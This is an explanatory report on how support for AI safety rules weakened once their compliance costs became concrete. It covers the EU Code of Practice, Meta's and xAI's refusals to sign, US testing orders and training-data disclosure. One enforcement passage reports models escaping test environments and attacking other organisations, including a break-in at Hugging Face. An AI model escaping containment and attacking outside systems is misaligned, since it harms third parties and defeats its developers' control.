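# When agreement on AI safety rules broke down over the cost of complying

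## What had been agreed, and what counts as a breakdown

AI safety rules are the laws, executive orders and voluntary codes that govern how companies test their most capable models, what they publish about the dangers and what they report when something goes wrong. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, several American states and the White House all wrote such rules. Companies and their critics widely supported the general ideas, but support fell when a text specified who had to do what, by when and at what cost.

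Testing before release is a clear case. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, examine their models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. That same month White House officials were finishing an executive order under which developers could volunteer their newest models for inspection up to 90 days before release. Some companies in the talks wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to a CNN story carried by KRDO, which cited two unnamed sources and did not name the companies. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* contrasted the objection with the early access that Google and Microsoft had promised two weeks before. The reports therefore show that the industry both agreed to testing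 and objected to the longer period, but not that any one signatory did both. The order President Trump signed on 2 June gave the government 30 days, Fortune (2026) reported.

OpenAI's position is better documented. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that OpenAI lobbyist Chris Lehane broadly supported the 90-day draft. On 2 June, the company's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) went further and proposed making a CAISI evaluation compulsory for the most capable models before public release. It called for a legal time limit on the evaluation but suggested no number of days. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* objected to the restricted release, saying that "this kind of government access process" should not become "the long-term default".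 OpenAI still supported testing, and by September its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling the voluntary review of its next model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

### How people who disagree about the risk can back the same rule

A robust policy is a measure that looks worthwhile whether AI risk turns out to be high or low. A robust-policy coalition is the group of people and organizations that back such a measure despite disagreeing about the size of the risk.

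The best evidence that such measures exist comes from two groups of writers who agree on little else. One group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, and thinks AI will probably transform the world within about a decade. The other wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month, and expects gradual change like the change electricity brought. In November 2025 the two groups published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The first group gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can do. The second thought that for at least 50 years there would be many jobs in which humans beat the best AI. Yet both groups wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate models during and at the end of training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.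 They called many such actions "sensible in any possible future world".

The essay says that the two groups have different reasons for agreeing. Both want ways of controlling AI systems that work even if nobody learns how to train a system to share human values. The normal-technology group expects such controls to help manage AI's effects in general. The other group expects them to help with weaker systems but fail as AI grows more capable than people. Constitutional lawyers call this kind of deal an incompletely theorised agreement, in which the parties settle what to do without settling why.

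A little arithmetic shows why this works, and where it stops working. Let *p* be a person's probability that AI risk is high, *H* the benefit of a measure if it is, *L* the smaller benefit if it isn't, and *C* the cost. The measure is worth having, by that person's lights, when

*pH* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*.

If *C* is smaller than *L*, the inequality holds for every value of *p*, so people need not agree on *p*. If *C* lies between *L* and *H*, the measure is worthwhile only to people who put *p* above (*C* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*). Suppose *H* is 100 and *L* is 10. At a cost of 5, everybody should sign. At a cost of 28, only those who put the chance of high risk above one in five should. A rise in cost can therefore shrink the coalition even if nobody has learned anything new about AI.

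Before a text exists, each supporter privately guesses the cost, *C*, and the guesses may be far apart. Companies may also refuse to comply with a measure whose benefit to society exceeds its cost at any level of risk, because each company weighs its own costs against its own share of the benefit.

Opinion polls on AI mostly measure support for rules before the burden of complying is known. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported polling by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI's danger to humanity. It found that 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing of models before release and 87% favoured a power to block models that threaten national security. As Kahn describes them, both proposals mention a benefit but not a delay.

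### Four measures with support on record

By the end of 2025 four measures had backing of this general sort.

A published safety framework states which dangerous capabilities a developer looks for and what the developer will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies promised to publish these frameworks, and California made them a legal requirement the following year. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists a documented framework first among the elements that the California, New York and Illinois laws share.

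Several signed agreements are evidence that AI companies had accepted testing before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, under President Biden, and CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. The idea had therefore survived a change of government before anyone proposed a specific number of days for testing. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), which reported the failed signing in May, still described tech companies as "broadly supportive" of model testing.

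Incident reports are notices to a regulator or the public that a model has done something dangerous or been stolen. In their joint essay in Asterisk, both groups wanted companies to tell the public about safety incidents quickly.

Documentation means the records a developer keeps of how it trained and tested its model and what the model can't do. These records are for regulators and for other firms that build on the model. The EU's AI Act requires them, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 shows companies one way to keep them. In its June proposal, OpenAI counted American companies' signatures on that Code among the building blocks of a safety regime.

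All this agreement was on general terms rather than their definitions. A company can sincerely endorse incident reporting in general and still be appalled by the particular definition it gets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal, compared the proposal's phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still had not settled how to define an incident that a company must report.

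### Five kinds of compliance cost

Compliance cost is every burden a rule places on those who must follow it. There are five kinds, and companies rarely object to all of them at once.

- Administration, meaning staff and paperwork. Lehane warned that a patchwork of state laws would divert developers' resources, especially at small companies, from safety work.
- Delay. A lab that accepts a 90-day testing window ships later than one that doesn't, as Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, point out.
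- Disclosure of secrets. Testers see a model before competitors do, which is why the order of June 2026 provides for confidentiality and intellectual-property protection, in the wording that IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* quotes.
- Legal exposure. Under the AI Act the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
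- Disadvantage against rivals who are not bound. After a Chinese lab released a model that rivalled the best American ones, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules", a remark that The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported.

Reducing one of these burdens can increase another. Making a rule voluntary removes most of the legal exposure but worsens the competitive disadvantage, since a rival can stay out. A compulsory rule with the same 90-day period would hold back all domestic competitors equally and leave only foreign ones free. The length of the delay also depends as much on the tester as on the rule's wording. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month stretch in which companies released six models, and doubt that CAISI has the staff to handle that many. OpenAI proposed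 letting developers release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. That would cap the delay, but the Institute for Security and Technology noted that the requirement would then bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up.

### When an agreement has broken down

A case counts as a breakdown, rather than an ordinary political defeat, if it meets three conditions. First, someone supported the measure on record, in a vote, a signature or a public statement. Second, a text, or an official plan for carrying one out, then made the cost of complying specific by setting a date, a number of days, a list of documents or a fine. Third, people who had supported the measure refused, postponed or narrowed it.

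Opposition from the start therefore doesn't count as a breakdown, however effective it is. Ordinary drafting, in which negotiators trade clauses before anybody has committed to the substance, doesn't count either. The same applies when a supporter holds to terms it set at the outset. For example, OpenAI said in its first proposal for compulsory evaluations that CAISI should recommend changes but have no power to block a release. If OpenAI later opposes a bill that contains such a power, it will be keeping to its original position.

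The May 2026 order shows how the test applies. Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony, after calls from Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. One source told Axios that the president "just hates regulation". If that is true, he opposed the order from the start. Sacks is harder to place. Kahn reports that he had indicated he would not oppose the plan, which is less than supporting it, and then told Trump that voluntary vetting might work as a licensing regime. The drafters had already foreseen that objection and written into the text that the order created no licensing power. Musk's company had signed a testing agreement that month, so a refusal from him would come closest to a breakdown, but The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reports that he denies having killed the order. The companies that wanted 14 days meet the second and third conditions, but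 whether they meet the first depends on which companies they were.

Many cases, like this one, meet only some of the criteria for a breakdown. A legislature may vote for a bill that a governor then narrows, so the people who supported it are not the ones who narrowed it. Or the same company may support a rule and then seek to narrow it, citing cost when it has other reasons. A partial case is still evidence that agreement shrank as the text became more specific, but it is weaker evidence that cost was the cause.

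### The dates and terms of the main laws

The AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI anywhere, has two sets of rules, one of which covers how AI is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk, from banned uses, such as social scoring, down to uses with little or no risk. Most of the burden falls on high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI in regulated products or in listed sensitive areas, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit.

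The other track covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. These models can do many kinds of task, and other firms can build them into many products. Providers of general-purpose models must keep documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from such models.

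Lawmakers in Europe and the United States usually identify the most capable AI models by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train them. A FLOP is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers estimate the total as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act start at 10^26 FLOP and reserve their heaviest duties for large frontier developers, meaning those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

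The three state laws build on one another. According to Lehane, California set the basic disclosure rules, New York showed that a second state could adopt the approach, and Illinois added independent checks on what companies disclose.

| Date | European Union | US states |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | |
| February 2025 | First eight bans apply | |
| June 2025 | | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
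| July 2025 | Code of Practice for general-purpose models appears | |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin | |
| September 2025 | | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones and trims parts of the Act | |
| December 2025 | | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, on a promise of amendments |
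| January 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |
| June 2026 | EU adopts the Digital Omnibus on AI | |
| July 2026 | | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models; original start date for most high-risk rules | |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, applies | |
| January 2027 | | RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect |

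From August 2025 to August 2026, providers of general-purpose models had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce with fines. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported the end of this period on 2 August. Under the original Act, most of the high-risk rules would also have begun that day.

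## Refusals to sign the EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice turned the AI Act's broad duties for general-purpose models into tasks with deadlines. Most of the large Western developers signed it in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only one of the three chapters. (The EU has a separate code, on labelling AI-generated content, which had more than 180 signatories by August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has nothing to do with testing models or reporting incidents.)

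### How the drafts changed

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and other interested parties, according to Portugal Global, Portugal's trade agency. The chairs for the safety and security chapter were the AI researcher Matthias Samwald, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The experts went through three drafts and missed their original deadline of May 2025, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the legal duties began.

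The chairs and their deputies wrote of "difficult trade-offs" in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Two changes between drafts suggest what they meant.

The list of dangers that every company must assess shrank during drafting. The first draft, of November 2024, named six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept four. Automated AI research is now a capability that companies should look for when they trace where a risk might come from. The third draft made assessing discrimination optional, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final text includes discrimination among the examples that a company draws on when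 it compiles its own list of further risks. A company must therefore consider discrimination but may decide that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, whereas it must analyse the four named risks in every case.

The other change affects employees. The third draft contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against staff who went to the authorities with concerns about systemic risk. In the final text, non-retaliation is the last of seven examples of what a "healthy risk culture" might look like. The chairs seem to have been uneasy about this. In their statement, they asked the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to open its own channel for whistleblowers, and it had one by August 2026.

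Lobbying may not explain either change, since the chairs also cited legal constraints. But on these points, at least, the text Meta rejected in July was less demanding and cheaper to comply with than the drafts it had complained about.

### What the safety chapter requires

The chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The chairs who drafted it assumed this meant 5 to 15 companies.

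A signatory first writes a safety framework. For each of the four named risks, the company sets measurable tiers, usually of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when a future model will reach the next tier. It must finalize the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

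Next the company tests the particular model, works out how it could cause each kind of harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate". The company compares the result with its tiers, leaves a safety margin in case the model can do more than the tests showed, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The AI Office receives the company's reasoning but doesn't approve the release.

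The company sets out its reasoning in a model report, due by the day the model reaches the EU market. It must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. It also attaches at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the tests looked like. A company that is short of time may send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to complete the full one, if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. Companies generally update the reports for their most capable models every six months.

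The code requires outside evaluation both before and after release. Before release, independent testers must examine the model unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, or the company searched early for qualified testers and found none. After release, the company must give independent researchers free access to the model, its written chains of reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the ground rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

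Serious incidents have fixed deadlines. The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
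| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

An update follows at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

The 16 companies that signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024, including Meta and xAI, had already made most of the same kinds of commitments. They had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. But they had made those promises to the public at large, and each company designed its own documents. The Code added deadlines and required companies to send unredacted copies to a regulator that would soon have the power to fine them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

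### Who signed

The European Commission announced the first signatories, about 26 of them, on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began. Kroet (2025) named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM among them. By September 2026 the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The list had shrunk but lost none of its big developers. It still included the four that Kroet named, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha.

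xAI signed the safety chapter alone, because it objected to the rules on copyright. Meta isn't on the list at all. Neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, though a missing name isn't necessarily a refusal.

On 18 July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign the Code. His reasons were that it created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

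### Meta's reasons and the text of the Act

The complaint about uncertainty has some basis. According to the Code's statement of objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, found that the Code left several questions open, including the criteria for reporting serious incidents. Even the chairs warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP could soon bring hundreds of models under the safety duties, far more than the handful for which they had written the chapter.

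Uncertainty is a weak reason for Meta to refuse to sign, because most of it comes from the Act, which binds Meta anyway. Article 55 requires a provider to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Signatories at least know that this means five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, while companies outside the Code have to guess.

A company that hasn't signed the Code has more room to argue about what its duty requires, which may be an advantage. Suppose a company reports a breach after 12 days. If it signed, it has missed a deadline it publicly accepted, whereas if it didn't, its lawyers can maintain that 12 days was not an undue delay. Signing therefore makes the duty clearer and a lapse harder to defend, so a company that expects disputes with the regulator might reasonably prefer the vaguer duty.

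Kaplan did not specify which measures went beyond the Act. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Three parts of the safety chapter do not fit clearly under these four duties and may be among the measures Kaplan meant.

- Outside testing. The Act's preamble speaks of "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The Code makes external testing the rule and lists the exceptions.
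- Cybersecurity breaches. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. The Code adds serious breaches, including the theft of a model, as a category of their own.
- Company organisation. The Code presumes that a company has properly allocated responsibility for risk if, among other things, it gives oversight to a board committee and monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or products. Article 55 doesn't mention boards, although the preamble gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of good risk management.

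All three go further than the wording of Article 55, but not necessarily beyond its scope. The Act required the experts to spell out how companies should assess and manage systemic risk, which they could hardly have done by repeating the article. The Code's stated purpose, as quoted by Paul Weiss, is to help providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". Because the Code is voluntary, a company may skip outside testing if it can satisfy the Commission some other way. "Far beyond" seems to exaggerate a fair point about details.

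Some parts of the chapter would have been little burden for Meta, which was then releasing its Llama models for anyone to download. Under the Code, a company can meet its duty to give researchers access by publishing a model's parameters, and it then no longer has to guard that model against theft. But monitoring is harder for such a company because it can't see what people do with copies on their own computers, and withdrawing a model that thousands of people have downloaded is nearly impossible.

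Meta's refusal meets all three conditions for a breakdown. Meta had signed the Seoul pledge, the Code then made the cost of similar promises specific, and Meta declined to sign. The evidence that it refused because of the cost is weaker. Kaplan had already called the Code's demands unworkable in February 2025, when the second draft was current, and Meta still refused after the Code was softened. If Meta had objected to particular measures, it could also have signed a single chapter, as xAI did. Meta opened its July announcement by saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", which sounds more like an objection to EU regulation in general.

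### The call for a two-year pause

A week before the Code appeared, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies sent the Commission a letter asking it to pause the AI Act for two years. The companies included Airbus, BNP Paribas, the chip-equipment maker ASML, and Mistral, France's leading AI developer. The pause would cover the rules on general-purpose models, due the following month, and those on high-risk systems, due in August 2026. The executives complained that EU rules had become unclear and overlapping. Kaplan cited the letter in support of Meta's decision.

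The letter asked for a pause, which would have suspended the legal duties themselves, whereas Meta's refusal to sign the code left them in place. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, answered that there would be no pause. The rules for general-purpose models were not paused, but the Digital Omnibus later delayed the high-risk rules.

Most of the companies behind the letter use AI or build it into products, and they had made no AI safety pledge to retreat from. Mistral had signed the Seoul pledge in 2024. It asked for the pause in early July 2025 and, when the timetable held, signed the Code within weeks. These actions were consistent because Mistral's objection was to the timetable. A company can prefer having no rule for two years and still decide, once the rule is certain to apply, that signing is the cheapest way to comply.

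### What a refusal costs

A company that doesn't sign the Code still has every duty in the Act, but it loses the easiest way of proving that it has complied. Signatories can point to the Code, which the European Commission says brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. Meta has to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance for all its duties, and xAI has to do so for its duties on transparency and copyright. In guidelines published the same month as the Code, the Commission suggested that such companies compare their own measures with the Code's, point by point, and warned them to expect more requests for information. Refusing the Code may therefore save a company little work, since it may end up going through the Code anyway. Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

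In the first year these costs were mostly theoretical, because the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that officials planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists until then. Enforcement starts later, in August 2027, for models already on the market when the duties began, including Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025.

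Refusing is also less risky if the regulator has too few staff to check compliance. The chairs wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. In 2026, before the new powers began, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the EU market. An incomplete or misleading answer to a request can bring a fine even if the company has broken no other rule, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a German account of these powers. Before ordering a measure, the Commission normally holds talks with the company, and it can make any commitments the company offers there binding.

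The first cases had already arisen. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were in talks with both companies by 31 July.

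The Commission used its new powers for the first time in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received formal questions about security against theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release, all of which the safety chapter covers. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

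Despite the Commission's close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Bengio and Samwald, who had helped write the safety chapter, sit on the panel.

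Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its requests, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

An investigation would have to settle whether the Act covers the two incidents, which happened during tests. Some lawyers argue that it doesn't, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. But that exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test that ends with a break-in at another company. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, so the Commission could treat the escapes as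 a failure of risk assessment, the approach Bloomberg's sources described.

The Code is much clearer than the Act about models that have not yet been released. Its signatories, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the signatories promised more than the law could have required, and Meta's complaint about scope had more merit than it seemed to in 2025.

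Enforcement also carries a risk for the EU. In July 2026, the EU fined Google $1 billion under its digital competition rules, and President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs in response, according to The Next Web. A fine on another American company could bring the same threat.

The Commission has not announced any action against companies for staying out of the Code, and it would have no legal ground for such action. Its largest batch of requests, to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright. It wrote to developers, both signatories and non-signatories, that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had been in touch, and neither did four of the signatories. By early December 2026, the two companies closest to a formal investigation, OpenAI and Anthropic,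 had both signed the whole Code.

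## Copyright and training-data disclosure

AI developers train their models on books, articles, pictures and web pages that mostly belong to other people. Whether they need permission is a question about authors' rights and has little bearing on whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The EU's AI Act, however, covers both copyright and safety. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds safety duties for the most capable models. The AI Office supervises both sets of duties, both carry the same maximum fine, and the Code of Practice has chapters on copyright, safety and transparency.

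A dispute over either the copyright rules or the safety rules in the AI Act can hold up the other. The two-year pause that European executives requested in July 2025 would have suspended both. Companies may have more reason to fight the copyright rules, because a list of training data can become evidence in a lawsuit, whereas testing a model takes staff and time. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Under the AI Act, only a company with a turnover of about $50 billion or more could face a fine that large. For a smaller developer, a disclosure that helps plaintiffs could cost more than the fine for withholding it, though the Commission can also order a model off the market.

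### The copyright chapter

Since 2019, EU law has let companies copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material) if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out by reserving the right. The AI Act requires a policy for complying with copyright law and, in particular, for finding and respecting opt-outs.

The Code turns this duty into five measures, out of the 40 that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts in the whole text. A signatory sets out its policy in a single document and makes named parts of the organisation responsible for it. Its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, may not bypass paywalls. They must skip sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale, and must obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages a website wants crawlers to avoid.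 The company must also take proportionate precautions against its model reproducing protected training material, and give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain. The chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, states that following these measures doesn't amount to compliance with copyright law, which remains a matter for the courts.

Paul Weiss thought the copyright policy requirement "fairly loose" because the Code specifies little about what the policy must contain. Although the safety chapter became milder between drafts, the copyright chapter became stricter in at least one place. The Irish law firm William Fry pointed out that earlier drafts required "reasonable efforts" to avoid pirate sites, while the final text requires companies to exclude them.

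The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, objected as soon as the final text appeared. According to Piracy Monitor's *EU's AI Code of Practice includes transparency, copyright and security requirements*, it said that the complaints procedure, the requirements for search engines and the "vague processes" for developing new kinds of opt-out all went beyond the Act. Its objection to the complaints procedure is reasonable, since Article 53 doesn't mention complaints. Its objection on search engines is weaker, because the chapter only encourages search engine companies to make sure that a website's opt-out from AI training doesn't harm the site's place in search results.

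### What the training-data template reveals

Every provider must publish the public summary, whether or not it signed the Code, and the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't apply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's format. The provider must publish the summary by the day the model reaches the EU market. How much it must disclose depends on where the data came from.

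| Source of the data | What the provider must publish | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Name of and link to each large one, meaning over 3% of the public data of that type; a general description of the rest | Names of the smaller datasets |
| Web pages it collected | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains; individual pages and works |
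| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for text, images, audio or video | Who the licensors are and what they were paid |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that aren't already public |
| Its own users | Whether it used their data, and from which services | How much it used |
| Output of other AI models | Names of models on the market; information about any others | How much it used |

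The provider also gives the total amount of each type of data, but only in broad bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. The exact mix of sources, which a competitor might value more than any single name, stays secret. Small companies list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The Commission says this balances trade secrets against the ability of authors, users and others to enforce their rights. Rightsholders thought it favoured the developers. On 30 July 2025 a coalition of about 40 organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and producers complained that the Code, the Commission's guidelines and the template together failed to deliver what they had been promised in the Act.

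A developer that collects pages from 10 million domains must list 1 million of them, which will include the big newspapers and picture libraries. An illustrator's small personal website will probably be among the other 9 million. The Commission recommends that developers answer questions about unlisted domains, but they don't have to. Even when a domain is listed, that doesn't prove the developer used a particular picture from it, and the AI Office won't check individual works. The Code's rules on crawling cover only crawlers that a developer runs or commissions. If a developer downloads a collection that somebody else scraped, ordinary copyright law still applies, but the Code's commitment to obey robots.txt doesn't.

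Compliance began slowly. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched developers' websites, model pages and technical reports in January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish these summaries began. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but many large providers had released updated models since the duty began. Four of the six companies had signed the entire Code.

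Only four documents were clearly labelled as summaries. They came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI, whose image model uses only licensed data. The researchers scored these and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, checking up to 242 items in each. The Swiss summary scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. Its answer to a question about whether public data had been used was that the company "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

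Developers with little to hide published first. The Swiss models are open by design, and a company that licenses all its data has almost nothing to fill in. One would expect this order if the main burden were disclosure and the lawsuits it might bring, rather than the paperwork, which is much the same for everyone and easier for large companies to afford. But the Commission couldn't fine anyone until August 2026, so some large developers may have been waiting. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required.

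### xAI's partial signature

On 31 July 2025 xAI announced that it would sign the Code's safety chapter. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quoted the company as saying it "supports AI safety" but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". The company also said the copyright provisions were "clearly" an overreach.

Most refusals mix several objections together, as Meta's did. xAI's choice is unusually clear because the company judged the chapters at the same time, under the same law and regulator. The cost of complying did not stop xAI from signing the safety chapter, which meant accepting outside testing, deadlines as short as two days for reporting incidents, and a duty to send its safety framework to Brussels unredacted. It rejected a complaints procedure and a promise to obey robots.txt.

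It is less clear that copyright was the expensive part. xAI also did not sign the transparency chapter, which is mostly a form for documenting a model, and its statement gave no specific reason for that. The company may have disliked disclosure in general, with copyright only the most prominent example.

Accepting the safety chapter may also have required relatively little more of xAI, which had already promised in Seoul to set risk thresholds and keep to them. It had made no comparable promise about copyright. Its refusal of the copyright measures therefore isn't a breakdown of agreement, because xAI had never supported them.

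Other companies accepted the same chapters. Google signed the whole Code while warning about the effects of the EU's rules, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Amazon also signed the whole Code, and both companies did so even though their trade association had condemned the copyright measures. Of the 22 companies on the European Commission's list, xAI is the only one that signed just part of the Code. Its choice shows at most that copyright and disclosure could deter a developer that was willing to accept the safety rules.

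### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California covers training-data disclosure in a separate law, AB 2013, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must address, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted material. Developers must also state whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether and why they cleaned it. The law does not exempt small companies. It sets no penalty of its own, but the state can probably enforce it under its general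 law against unfair competition.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In January it asked the court to suspend the law while the case went on.

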